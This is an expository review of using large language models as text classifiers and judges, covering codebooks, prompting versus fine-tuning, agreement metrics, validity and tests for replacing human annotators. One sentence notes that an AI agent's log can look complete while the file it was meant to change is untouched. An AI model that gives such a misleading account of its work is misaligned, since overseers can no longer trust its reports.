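# Using large language models as classifiers and judges in research: accuracy, cost and validity

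## How a language model labels text, and how its labels are scored

Text classification means giving each text in a collection a label from a fixed list. The label might record the topic of a news article, the stance of a post, or whether a chatbot refused a harmful request. Social scientists call this work coding or annotation, and traditionally they paid people to do it. Computer scientists used these labels to train special-purpose programs. Since 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT outperformed paid online workers on several tasks of this kind, researchers have increasingly used large language models for this work. These models have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and they can follow instructions in ordinary language.

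### One news story, from codebook to score

Political scientists who study unrest in Pakistan need to sort thousands of short news reports by type of event. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested several language models on this task, and one of the news reports they used illustrates each step. In it, Shia schoolboys demonstrated for the release of a detained student. They were about to disperse when they met Rangers, a paramilitary force, at a barricade, and scuffles and gunfire followed.

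Before coders can label such a report, someone has to write a codebook, which contains the definitions and rules they follow. The codebook for Pakistan lists twelve types of event. It defines a riot as a clash in which neither side is a state force. A violent political demonstration is one where a crowd gathers over a political matter and violence follows, whether the crowd or the police started it. The scene at the barricade doesn't count as a riot because the Rangers are a state force, though many readers would call it one.

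The researchers then built a prompt, the text that goes into the model. It contained a short instruction, the definitions of all twelve types with clarifications and examples, the news report, and a reminder to answer with only the name of one label. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model (one anybody can download and run), returned "violent political demonstration" and then, despite the reminder, several sentences of explanation. A few lines of code extracted the label by matching the start of the reply against the list of valid labels. The last step is to compare the extracted label with a reference label, usually one a human coder gave the same text, and record a match or an error.

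Errors can enter at each of these steps. Often there is no codebook to start from. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated political science studies, most of which had not published their codebooks, so the researchers drafted new ones from the articles with the help of GPT-5.5 and checked every component against the source. Extracting the label from the reply can also fail. When Halterman and Keith gave Mistral-7B a codebook of 142 categories for party manifestos, 45% of the replies they inspected broke the format rules, some by offering two labels and some by inventing one. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend structured output, a setting that forces the reply into a given form, such as a single whole number from 0 to 2. The reference label may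 also be wrong. Halterman and Keith judged that the human coders had erred on 4% to 10% of the items in their three samples, so even a flawless labeller would have scored below 100%.

### Labelling texts and judging models

In a study of protests or party manifestos, the model labels text written by people, and the labels become a variable in the analysis. The other large use is to label text written by another language model, and a model in this role is called an LLM judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being evaluated, C is the accompanying context, such as a scoring guide or a correct answer, and ŷ is the verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to reward a model during training and to filter machine-written training data.

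*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the formats that are still in use. A judge model either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. In both formats, it may also be given a reference solution. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring single answers avoids this problem, but the scores can shift when the judge model changes. Deciding whether a reply is a refusal is single-answer judging with two possible scores. This is ordinary text classification, so the usual measures of classification quality apply.

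You et al. point out that the evidence a judge needs may lie outside the text. An AI agent's log can look complete even though the file the agent was supposed to change is still in its old state, and a judge that reads only the log cannot detect this. Social research has a similar problem. Fang et al. note that social media posts hold few clues to their author's personality, and no labeller can recover information that is missing from the posts.

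### Two routes from text to label

The older route uses an encoder, a model such as BERT or RoBERTa that reads text and does not write it. Its developers train it first on general text, by hiding words and having it predict them. RoBERTa has 125 million or 354 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model computes, depending on the version. For each text it computes a list of numbers, h, that summarises the content. To obtain a classifier, a researcher adds one layer on top, with a list of weights wₖ for each label k, and turns the results into probabilities:

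P(label k) = exp(wₖ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

The researcher then runs labelled examples through the model and adjusts the weights, including the encoder's, so that the correct labels become more probable. This is called fine-tuning. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa with four passes through each training set. A fine-tuned encoder cannot output a label outside the list, because the formula covers only the listed labels. It also cannot use written instructions, so the codebook influences it only through the examples that coders used it to label.

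A large language model uses the same formula with a much longer sum. As Fang and colleagues explain, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A prompt that asks whether a student's goal is "specific" or "vague" makes those two words the likely continuations, and the one the model outputs is the label. A prompted model thus labels texts from written instructions, with its weights unchanged. The codebook influences the label as text in the prompt, and so does each label's name, together with what the model has learned about that word elsewhere.

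A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also includes a handful of labelled examples. In *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 label film reviews by giving it examples such as "a feast for the eyes", labelled "positive", and "boring and obvious", labelled "negative", followed by the review to be labelled. The examples show the model where the boundary between labels lies, but they don't change its weights, so the next prompt has to include them again.

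Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before the label. Each new token depends on those before it, so the label also depends on the reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of mathematics in 2023, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with their default prompt, in 6 with chain-of-thought and in 3 with a reference solution.

Researchers can also fine-tune the large model itself. Halterman and Keith trained Mistral-7B on examples that each contained a codebook, a news report and the correct label, updating only a small fraction of its weights to save memory. Its score on the Pakistani reports rose from 0.53 to 0.82 out of 1. A model trained this way is a "trained classifier" rather than a prompted model in the sense above. The term covers any model, large or small, whose weights have been adjusted on labelled examples of the task.

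The routes differ most in how much labelled data they need. A prompted model can start with none, whereas the training sets that Edwards and Camacho-Collados used ranged from 517 to 143,614 texts. Halterman and Keith had nearly 21,000 training reports from Pakistan, although their model stopped improving after about a tenth of its training examples.

Measuring how well a language model labels text requires reference labels. Fang and colleagues advise dividing these into three parts: 10–20% for trying out prompts freely, 40–60% for choosing among the best prompts, and 20–30% held back for the final score. The held-back labels are needed because, even if ten prompts are equally good, one will score highest on any given sample by luck, and that score will overstate how well it does on new texts.

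Some projects combine the routes by using a large model to label the training data for a small one. Ding and colleagues trained BERT on 3,000 film reviews labelled by GPT-3. It reached 87.75% accuracy on human-labelled test reviews, compared with 88.47% when trained on the same number of human-labelled reviews.

### Scoring the labels

Suppose a safety team has 1,000 chatbot replies to harmful requests, and careful human reviewers have found that 300 comply and 700 refuse. An LLM judge correctly labels 240 of the 300 as "complies" and wrongly gives 35 of the refusals the same label. With "complies" as the positive label, the judge has 240 true positives, 60 false negatives, 35 false positives and 665 true negatives.

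Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that are right. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of the real positives that the judge marks positive, and specificity is the share of the real negatives that it marks negative. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. The table also scores a useless labeller that answers "refusal" every time.

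| Measure | Calculation for the judge | Judge | Always "refusal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (240 + 665) / 1,000 | 90.5% | 70% |
| Precision | 240 / (240 + 35) | 0.87 | undefined |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 240 / 300 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Specificity | 665 / 700 | 0.95 | 1 |
| F1 | 2 × 240 / (2 × 240 + 35 + 60) | 0.83 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.905 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) | 0.77 | 0 |
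| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (1,999 × 95) / (1,425 × 575) | 0.77 | −0.18 |

Accuracy makes the useless labeller look better than it is because refusals are common. Its F1 score is low here only because "complies" is the positive label. With "refusal" as the positive label, the useless labeller gets an F1 of 0.82 and the judge gets 0.93. An F1 score therefore means little unless the researchers state which label they counted as positive, or how they averaged over labels.

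Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) add in *Balanced Accuracy* that precision and F1 change with how common the behaviour is. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, labels 1,000 replies of which only 20 comply, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 49. Precision falls from 0.87 to 0.25, while accuracy rises to 94.7%.

They prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, and their argument starts from what judges are for. If a share x of a chatbot's replies comply, the judge will report a share of

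y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

In the example, the judge reports a rate of 27.5% when the true rate is 30%. If two chatbots' true rates differ by ten points, the judge will report a difference of 7.5 points, because it shrinks every difference by the factor sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75. This factor is Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is the same quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 100,000 simulated contests between judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that was best at ranking chatbots in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The argument assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on every chatbot, which researchers would have to check.

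Another measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the usual formula, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the example, the reviewers label 30% of replies as compliant and the judge labels 27.5%. Two labellers working at random in those proportions would agree on 0.30 × 0.275 + 0.70 × 0.725 = 59% of items. The judge agrees with the reviewers on 90.5%, so its kappa is about 0.77, or roughly three quarters of the possible improvement over chance. The useless labeller agrees with the reviewers on 70%, exactly the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

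Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from the disagreements between labellers. For two labellers and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, simplifies it to 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁), where n is the total number of labels from both labellers (2,000), d is the number of items on which they disagree (95), and n₀ and n₁ are the number of times each label occurs in that total. Alpha and kappa are usually close. They differ when the labellers use the labels in very different proportions, because kappa estimates chance agreement from each labeller's own proportions and alpha uses the pooled proportions. This is why the useless labeller's alpha is below zero. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a flaw in kappa, since systematic disagreement between coders can raise it.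 Alpha can also be used with more than two labellers, missing labels and ordered scales.

Neither coefficient has a natural pass mark, so a sensible comparison is how well people agree with each other on the same task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.52 between its judge and a human coder on one category, and 0.54 between two human experts. This suggests that the category is hard to apply and that the judge is about as good at it as a second expert, though the two may make different kinds of mistake. An overall kappa can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports overall kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for three judges of replies to users with psychosis, but values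 on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Both coefficients mislead when nearly every item has the same label. In one category of *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), human annotators agreed on 97.6% of labels, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for several labellers, was 0.32. Refusals often produce such lopsided data, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa. In the earlier example, the judge's kappa would drop from 0.77 to 0.36 on the set with only 20 compliant replies, even though it would recognise each kind of reply as well as before. Collot and colleagues reject agreement coefficients for choosing judges because they consider correcting for chance irrelevant once the true answer is known. That seems right where a true answer exists, but for stance or tone the reference is often one more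 reader's opinion, and a comparison with human agreement is more informative.

### Reliability and validity

These numbers all compare one set of labels with another. Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same labels. For language models, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) divides it into agreement across repeated runs, different prompts and different models. Validity is whether the labels capture the concept the researcher has in mind. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) notes that coders "can agree consistently on the wrong thing", so reliable labels may not be valid.

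Coding schemes define "protest" differently. Halterman and Keith point out that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO, another scheme for coding political events, excludes them. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem using four levels: the loose background concept, the precise version that researchers settle on, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. A prompt with only the instruction "label the protests" skips the second level, the precise definition.

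A model may not follow a label's definition even when the prompt includes it. Halterman and Keith swapped the label names so that each appeared above another label's definition. Their models' accuracy fell, which suggests that the models relied on the names. These were small models from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models, but researchers can run the same test on any model.

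Using a stronger model does not help when the judge is asked the wrong question. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together and one of them had been given a false destination. When every agent saw the others' messages, the hallucination rate reported by the judge rose from 0.29 to 0.55, and Rodrigues first concluded that the error was spreading. But the judge had been told to flag any statement that conflicted with the facts, so it marked an agent as hallucinating for writing something like "the booking record has Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues then relabelled the messages with three judge models from different companies. Counting every mention of a wrong value reproduced most of the rise, but the rise disappeared when he counted only values that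 an agent put forward as its own. The new labels come from a handful of invented scenarios and have not been checked by a human, but the flaw in the original instruction is clear without them.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found the widest gap between reproducibility and validity. They studied 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on its AI Act, from organisations and individuals who had also answered survey questions about their concerns. Qwen3.5, a large open-weight model, scored each submission for the same concerns. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99, but the scores' correlations with the survey answers were between 0.03 and 0.18. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists agreement with other measurements of the same concept as one component of validity, and the scores lacked it.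 Human readers might have come no closer to the survey answers, because a submission to a regulator is a public argument, and business associations sounded more worried in theirs than in the survey.

Random labelling errors mostly blur a relationship and make it harder to detect, but errors that lean one way can produce a false finding, and labelling more texts does not remove them. Fang and colleagues had a model score how specific students' goals were, from 0 to 2, in ten conversations. It differed from the experts on seven, scoring one point too high each time. Its explanation for one of these scores showed that it was also counting whether the goals were measurable, which is a different concept. Changes to the prompt raised alpha from 0.22 to 0.89.

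Researchers take three views on how to use labels from language models. Some think prompted models now label text at least as well as people and can replace human coders. Others, including Edwards and Camacho-Collados, think a small classifier trained on examples of the task is still the better tool. Fang and colleagues, along with many statisticians and methodologists, treat model labels as measurements that contain errors, and say researchers must check them against human labels before relying on the results.

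## The case for letting models replace human coders

The first view is that a prompted model now labels text as well as the people a researcher could realistically hire, and that when the two disagree, there is no general reason to prefer the person's label. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) take this view in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*. They compared OpenAI's GPT models with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks and found the models "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". OpenAI funded the work and employs Asirvatham, so independent evidence matters, and there is a good deal of it.

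### Beating crowd workers, then experts

Much of the early enthusiasm came from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). Trained political science students, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and ChatGPT (then running gpt-3.5-turbo) used the same instructions to label 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation on social media. The tasks ranged from deciding whether a tweet was relevant to choosing among fourteen policy frames. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, and it cost less than $0.003 per label.

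That model is long obsolete, but the study's design has a problem that still matters. It measured accuracy against the students' labels, using only texts on which two students agreed. ChatGPT could therefore score higher than the crowd workers but not higher than the students, because any departure from the students' labels counted as an error. Gilardi and colleagues also found that two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91% to 97% of texts, depending on the randomness setting, compared with 79% for two students. This comparison favours the model, because two runs of one model are more like one person coding twice than two people coding independently.

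To test whether a model can do better than experts, a researcher needs correct answers that don't come from coders. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers at Annotating Political Social Media Messages*, used the task of guessing a politician's party from a single Twitter message. Party membership is a matter of public record, so a researcher can score people and models against the same answers.

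He ran GPT-4 on messages from 11 countries and compared it with human coders for the United States. On 500 American messages, half from each party, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83.0%, or 86.0% when they voted. Votes among ten crowd workers reached 85.4%, and a BERT classifier trained on 10,000 other messages reached 80.8%. GPT-4 was less accurate in the other countries. It still scored higher than the trained classifiers in every country, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

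One message praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly classified the writer as a Republican, and the reasons it gave when prompted included the party's opposition to abortion. Törnberg cautions that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

The model's success is narrower than it looks, because the task was to infer a fact about the writer, and broad knowledge of politics helps a lot with that. Coding from a codebook requires applying a definition that may conflict with ordinary usage, as in the Pakistani report, where a violent clash did not count as a riot. Some labels, such as whether a speech is "emotive", also can't be checked against a public record.

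Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) scored models and skilled coders against answers that experts had settled by deliberation. The tasks, such as listing every municipality an article mentions, used Spanish news articles about municipal finances. According to Esade's *LLMs outperforming humans in complex text analysis is good news for researchers*, a summary from Bermejo's own business school, the study used 210 articles, and models ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the coders.

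In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues had models read whole party manifestos and place each party on six policy scales, then compared the placements with surveys of political experts. The two typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, close to the correlation the researchers would expect between two independent surveys, and open-weight models gave consistent results. The models and experts diverged on decentralisation, however. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to parties leaving unpopular positions out of their manifestos. If so, the experts presumably knew things that the text did not contain.

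### Agreement where nobody has the answer

Most concepts in social research have no public record or expert survey to check a model's labels against. Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean address this situation in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They ask whether a model agrees with a person about as often as another person does, and whether models and people have trouble with the same texts.

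Three researchers took one concept, such as negative campaigning, gun control or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Thirteen models, from Mistral-7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled every text yes or no. Each researcher also labelled every text independently, and 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each. The models, researchers and crowd workers all used the same codebooks.

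The researchers' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87 for negative campaigning but about zero for emotive rhetoric, so they split the studies into two halves.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people (all models except Mistral-7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
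| Models' raw agreement with one person when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' raw agreement with one person when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

In the harder studies, every model but the weakest agreed with the people better than the people agreed with each other. This can easily happen when a model has few quirks of its own, because its disagreements with a person then come mostly from that person's quirks, whereas disagreements between two people come from the quirks of both. The crowd workers agreed with the three researchers less than the models did, by about 0.13 in alpha.

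The lower half of the table instead measures the plain share of matching labels. For each text, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of the three coders, checked whether the other two agreed, and compared each model's label with that of the coder they had set aside. When the other two disagree, the coder set aside must match one of them, since there are only two possible labels, and so belongs to the majority. The figure of 0.66 therefore means that on texts that split the coders two to one, the models chose the majority label about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for a coin flip.

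Models also disagreed with one another more often on texts that split the human coders. In the studies with higher human agreement, the chance that two randomly drawn models gave different labels was 0.075 where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. The pattern was almost the same in the other seven studies.

### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

When a model and a human coder label a speech differently, researchers usually record a model error. But the coder may have made a mistake, or the text and the codebook may permit both labels. Nakamura and colleagues argue that such ambiguity is common, because models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also dispute. If the disagreements came from flaws specific to the models, they should be spread across the whole collection, including texts that people find easy.

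An experiment with the codebook supports them. In one of the 14 studies, on the advice American officials gave during Cold War crises, the coders had to decide whether a passage discussed the adversary's domestic politics. Their alpha was about 0.27. The researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they labelled the same passages again, alpha rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the human coders at an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64.

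Some of the human coders' improvement may come from practice, since the same three people had already read the passages. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the old codebook was the problem. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that, on quality alone, there is little empirical reason to prefer attentive human coders. They recommend using several models and sending a person the texts on which the models disagree, so that the person can fix the codebook. This puts human effort where the rules are weakest, whereas a random sample would be mostly easy cases.

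Some texts will stay ambiguous however good the codebook is, and for these they propose "ambiguity-aware bounds". Let Ŷ be a text's label (1 for yes, 0 for no), let A be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't, and let N be the number of texts. The share of "yes" texts then lies between

(1/N) Σ (1 − A) Ŷ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − A) Ŷ + A]

The lower bound is the share of "yes" texts if every ambiguous text is treated as a "no", and the upper bound is the share if they are all treated as "yes". If 120 of 1,000 speeches are ambiguous and 264 of the other 880 are labeled "yes", the share of "yes" speeches is between 26.4% and 38.4%. The width of this range, 12 percentage points, equals the share of speeches that are ambiguous.

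Reading every text to find the ambiguous ones would defeat the purpose of using models, so researchers judge ambiguity themselves in a random sample and use disagreement between models to estimate it in the rest. They then use the sample to correct that estimate. If the models' disagreement flags 8% of the sampled texts but the researchers find 12% ambiguous, they widen the range for the whole collection by four percentage points.

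They tried this on a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. In a random sample of 200 speech segments, they judged 24 ambiguous. One, for example, called climate change a grave threat to humankind's survival but did not mention the Security Council, which the study's definition also required. The estimated relationship between a country's position and its rhetoric could change sign depending on how one classified such segments. Standard methods gave much narrower estimates because they assume each text has one correct label.

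Ambiguity in 12% of the texts was enough to leave the direction of a finding uncertain. The bounds depend on someone deciding which texts are ambiguous, and in their basic form they assume that the labels on all the other texts are correct. In an extended version, researchers also correct the model errors they find in the random sample.

### How good were the human coders?

The human benchmark in this comparison may have been low. The three coders were the researchers themselves, and they were not specialists in all 14 subjects. They also deliberately skipped the training, pilot coding and discussion of hard cases that textbooks recommend, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked. Nakamura and colleagues accept this limitation and say that their results do not show how models compare with trained expert coders.

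In reply, they compared their labels with those of the original coders for the three studies where they could, and disagreed with those coders no more than with each other. They also recruited five political scientists who work on the topics of two of the studies. Each labelled 20 texts, ten on which the models agreed and ten on which they disagreed. The specialists agreed with one another on 93% of the texts where the models agreed but only 60% of those where the models disagreed, which suggests that expertise does not resolve the hard cases.

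The third and strongest reply is that they repeated the exercise on three more datasets with detailed codebooks by other researchers. In one, a three-way classification task, the six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with each other, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.44 with them. In another, on nostalgia in political language, the figures were 0.56 for the original coders and 0.54 for GPT-5.5.

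On the third dataset, the collection of Pakistani news reports, the two models reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three researchers averaged 0.46. The models came closer to the project's own coders than three careful newcomers did, which is the relevant comparison for a researcher considering hiring newcomers. But the result also confirms that newcomers can be an easy standard to beat.

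Agreement between models and human coders does not show that the labels are valid. Both can agree on easy texts and still share a misreading, for instance by treating every angry speech as a moral one. Models learn from human writing, so shared misreadings are to be expected. Nakamura and colleagues claim only that agreement is one piece of evidence for validity, the same kind researchers have always accepted from human coders.

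That answer is fair, because human coders who shared a misreading would also look reliable. But the individual biases of several coders partly cancel out, while a single model repeats its biases across the whole collection, which can produce a false finding.

### A test for replacing an annotator

Comparing averages doesn't establish how close a model must come to human coders to replace them. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human annotators and a random sample of texts, usually 50 to 100. For each annotator, it tests whether the model represents the rest of the group as well as that annotator does.

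1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Let ρᶠ be the share of texts on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does. Let ρʰ be the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
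3. Choose ε, an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether ρʰ − ρᶠ is significantly smaller than ε. Give each text a value d of 1 if the person is closer to the others, −1 if the model is closer, and 0 for a tie. With n texts, d̄ as the mean of these values and s as their standard deviation, the t-statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n). If it is far enough below zero, the model beats this annotator.
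5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators whom the model beats, and the model passes if it is at least 0.5.

Suppose three trained students, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a model each label the same 100 posts as hostile or not hostile. The students all agree on 72 posts, and the model's label differs from theirs on 10 of these. Ana disagrees with the other two on 15 posts, Chloe on 11 and Ben on 2. The model's label matches the majority on 12 of the 15 posts where Ana disagrees, 8 of Chloe's 11 and 1 of Ben's 2.

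Now leave out Ana. On the ten posts where the model departs from a unanimous group, Ana is closer to the others. On the 12 posts where she stands alone and the model joins Ben and Chloe, the model is closer. All 78 remaining posts are ties. When Ben is the odd one out, for example, he and Chloe disagree, so any label matches exactly one of them. The same count for each student, with ε at 0.15, gives these results:

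| Student left out | Model closer | Student closer | Tie | ρʰ − ρᶠ | t | p | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10 | 78 | −0.02 | −3.61 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | 89 | 0.09 | −1.87 | 0.032 | No |
| Chloe | 8 | 10 | 82 | 0.02 | −3.05 | 0.001 | Yes |

Ben's p-value is below 0.05, but the correction for three tests lowers the threshold for the largest p-value to about 0.027, so the model does not beat him. It beats the other two students, which gives it a winning rate of 0.67, so it passes.

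The model's pass depends on the allowance, ε. With ε at zero, it would not have beaten any of the three people, because it is at best marginally closer to the group than Ana is. Results on real data also depend on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, all four failed on every dataset but one at values below 0.05, and nearly everything passed above 0.3. A pass therefore means that the model is close enough to be worth using given what people cost, which is a weaker claim than that it labels as well as they do.

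Across ten datasets and six models of the GPT-4o generation, at least one model passed on nine datasets with some form of prompt. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, the models that could process images passed on colour but did poorly on shape. On replies to young LGBT people seeking support, every model passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten criteria.

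### Testing without a fixed panel

This procedure follows individual annotators, so it requires a record of who labelled each text and enough labels from each person. In large projects, crowd workers often stop after a few items, and many published datasets omit the annotators' identities. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three inventors of the earlier test, removed these requirements in *ALTRA-TEST*. Eleven of the 20 datasets they collected could not have met them.

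Their version compares a panel of human labels with a mixed panel. A computer draws a sample of items with replacement and picks three human labels at random for each to form the human panel. The mixed panel is a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three. The computer calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both panels and repeats the process several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed panel's alpha is reliably no more than a small margin below the human panel's.

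With panels of three, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. The margin is smaller where people agree well, and the researcher no longer has to choose it according to the type of annotator. In simulations with known answers, the new test accepted more of the models that were better than the people, with the same rate of wrong acceptances.

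Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35.3% of the 201 model-dataset combinations with chain-of-thought prompts, and in 47.3% when each model used its best prompting technique. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one technique. In most passes, the model's label raised alpha, so it was more useful to the panel than another person would have been.

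One image dataset came with independent correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Models sometimes fail on tasks where people agree, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement is mostly ambiguity. On a text dataset about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, but replacing one label in three with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best under chain-of-thought prompting. The annotators plainly had a stable reading of these texts, and the models did not share it. The annotators may have learned conventions that the prompt left out, in which case a fuller codebook might close the gap. Until somebody shows that it does, people should keep coding this task.

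### Whose agreement sets the standard

Both tests assume that the annotators are right as a group. Calderon and colleagues prove that under their test, the ideal model for a labelling task always gives the majority label. This is sensible if the annotators are experts and expert judgment defines the concept. But if all three of Törnberg's experts had guessed that a Democrat wrote the Down syndrome message, the tests would have counted GPT-4's correct answer against it.

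Weak annotators distort the result in the other direction, because when they hardly agree, the model has little consensus to match. Omar and colleagues found that a model labelling at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. By that rule, the test could not justify replacing coders on the emotive rhetoric codebook, where the three Harvard coders agreed no better than chance. They also state that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators. Finding those errors takes evidence from outside the panel, such as the party records or the expert surveys.

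Whether a model passes also depends on who the human annotators are. In a dataset of judgements about whether chatbot conversations were safe, four models, each with its best prompt, passed the test against the whole pool of annotators. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them, and the other three models failed among the Latinx annotators.

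## The case for a small classifier trained on the task

On the loneliness dataset, annotators agreed with one another but not with the models, perhaps because the annotators followed conventions that the prompt left out. Supporters of trained classifiers think this happens often. They argue that a researcher who has labelled examples should train a model on them, because the examples show where the boundaries between categories lie. A prompted model has to infer those boundaries from a description and the ordinary meaning of the label names.

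Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, describe a dataset of hateful posts whose annotators also used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. A prompted model applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 test posts, whereas the annotators had given it to 150. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels might learn their wider usage.

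Computational social scientists used to build a custom classifier for each task, though *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) describes a shift of attention towards prompting. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, Bucher and Martini (2024) defend the older approach, pointing out that researchers who prompt a model still need labelled texts to check it. A team that already has to label a few hundred texts may not find it much of a burden to label a few hundred more for training.

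### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared RoBERTa with prompted versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight datasets, with 900 to 115,473 training texts each. RoBERTa's clearest win was at finding names of people, places and organisations in Wikipedia articles, where its F1 was 96 out of 100 against 77 for GPT-3.5. In two Canadian datasets, each with about 2,000 training examples, the task was to use Twitter profiles to identify which party each user favoured. RoBERTa beat GPT-4 among users who tweeted about the 2021 election (95 against 89) but lost among those who tweeted about COVID-19 (91 against 95). On American profiles, with only two parties to choose from, RoBERTa and GPT-4 were level.

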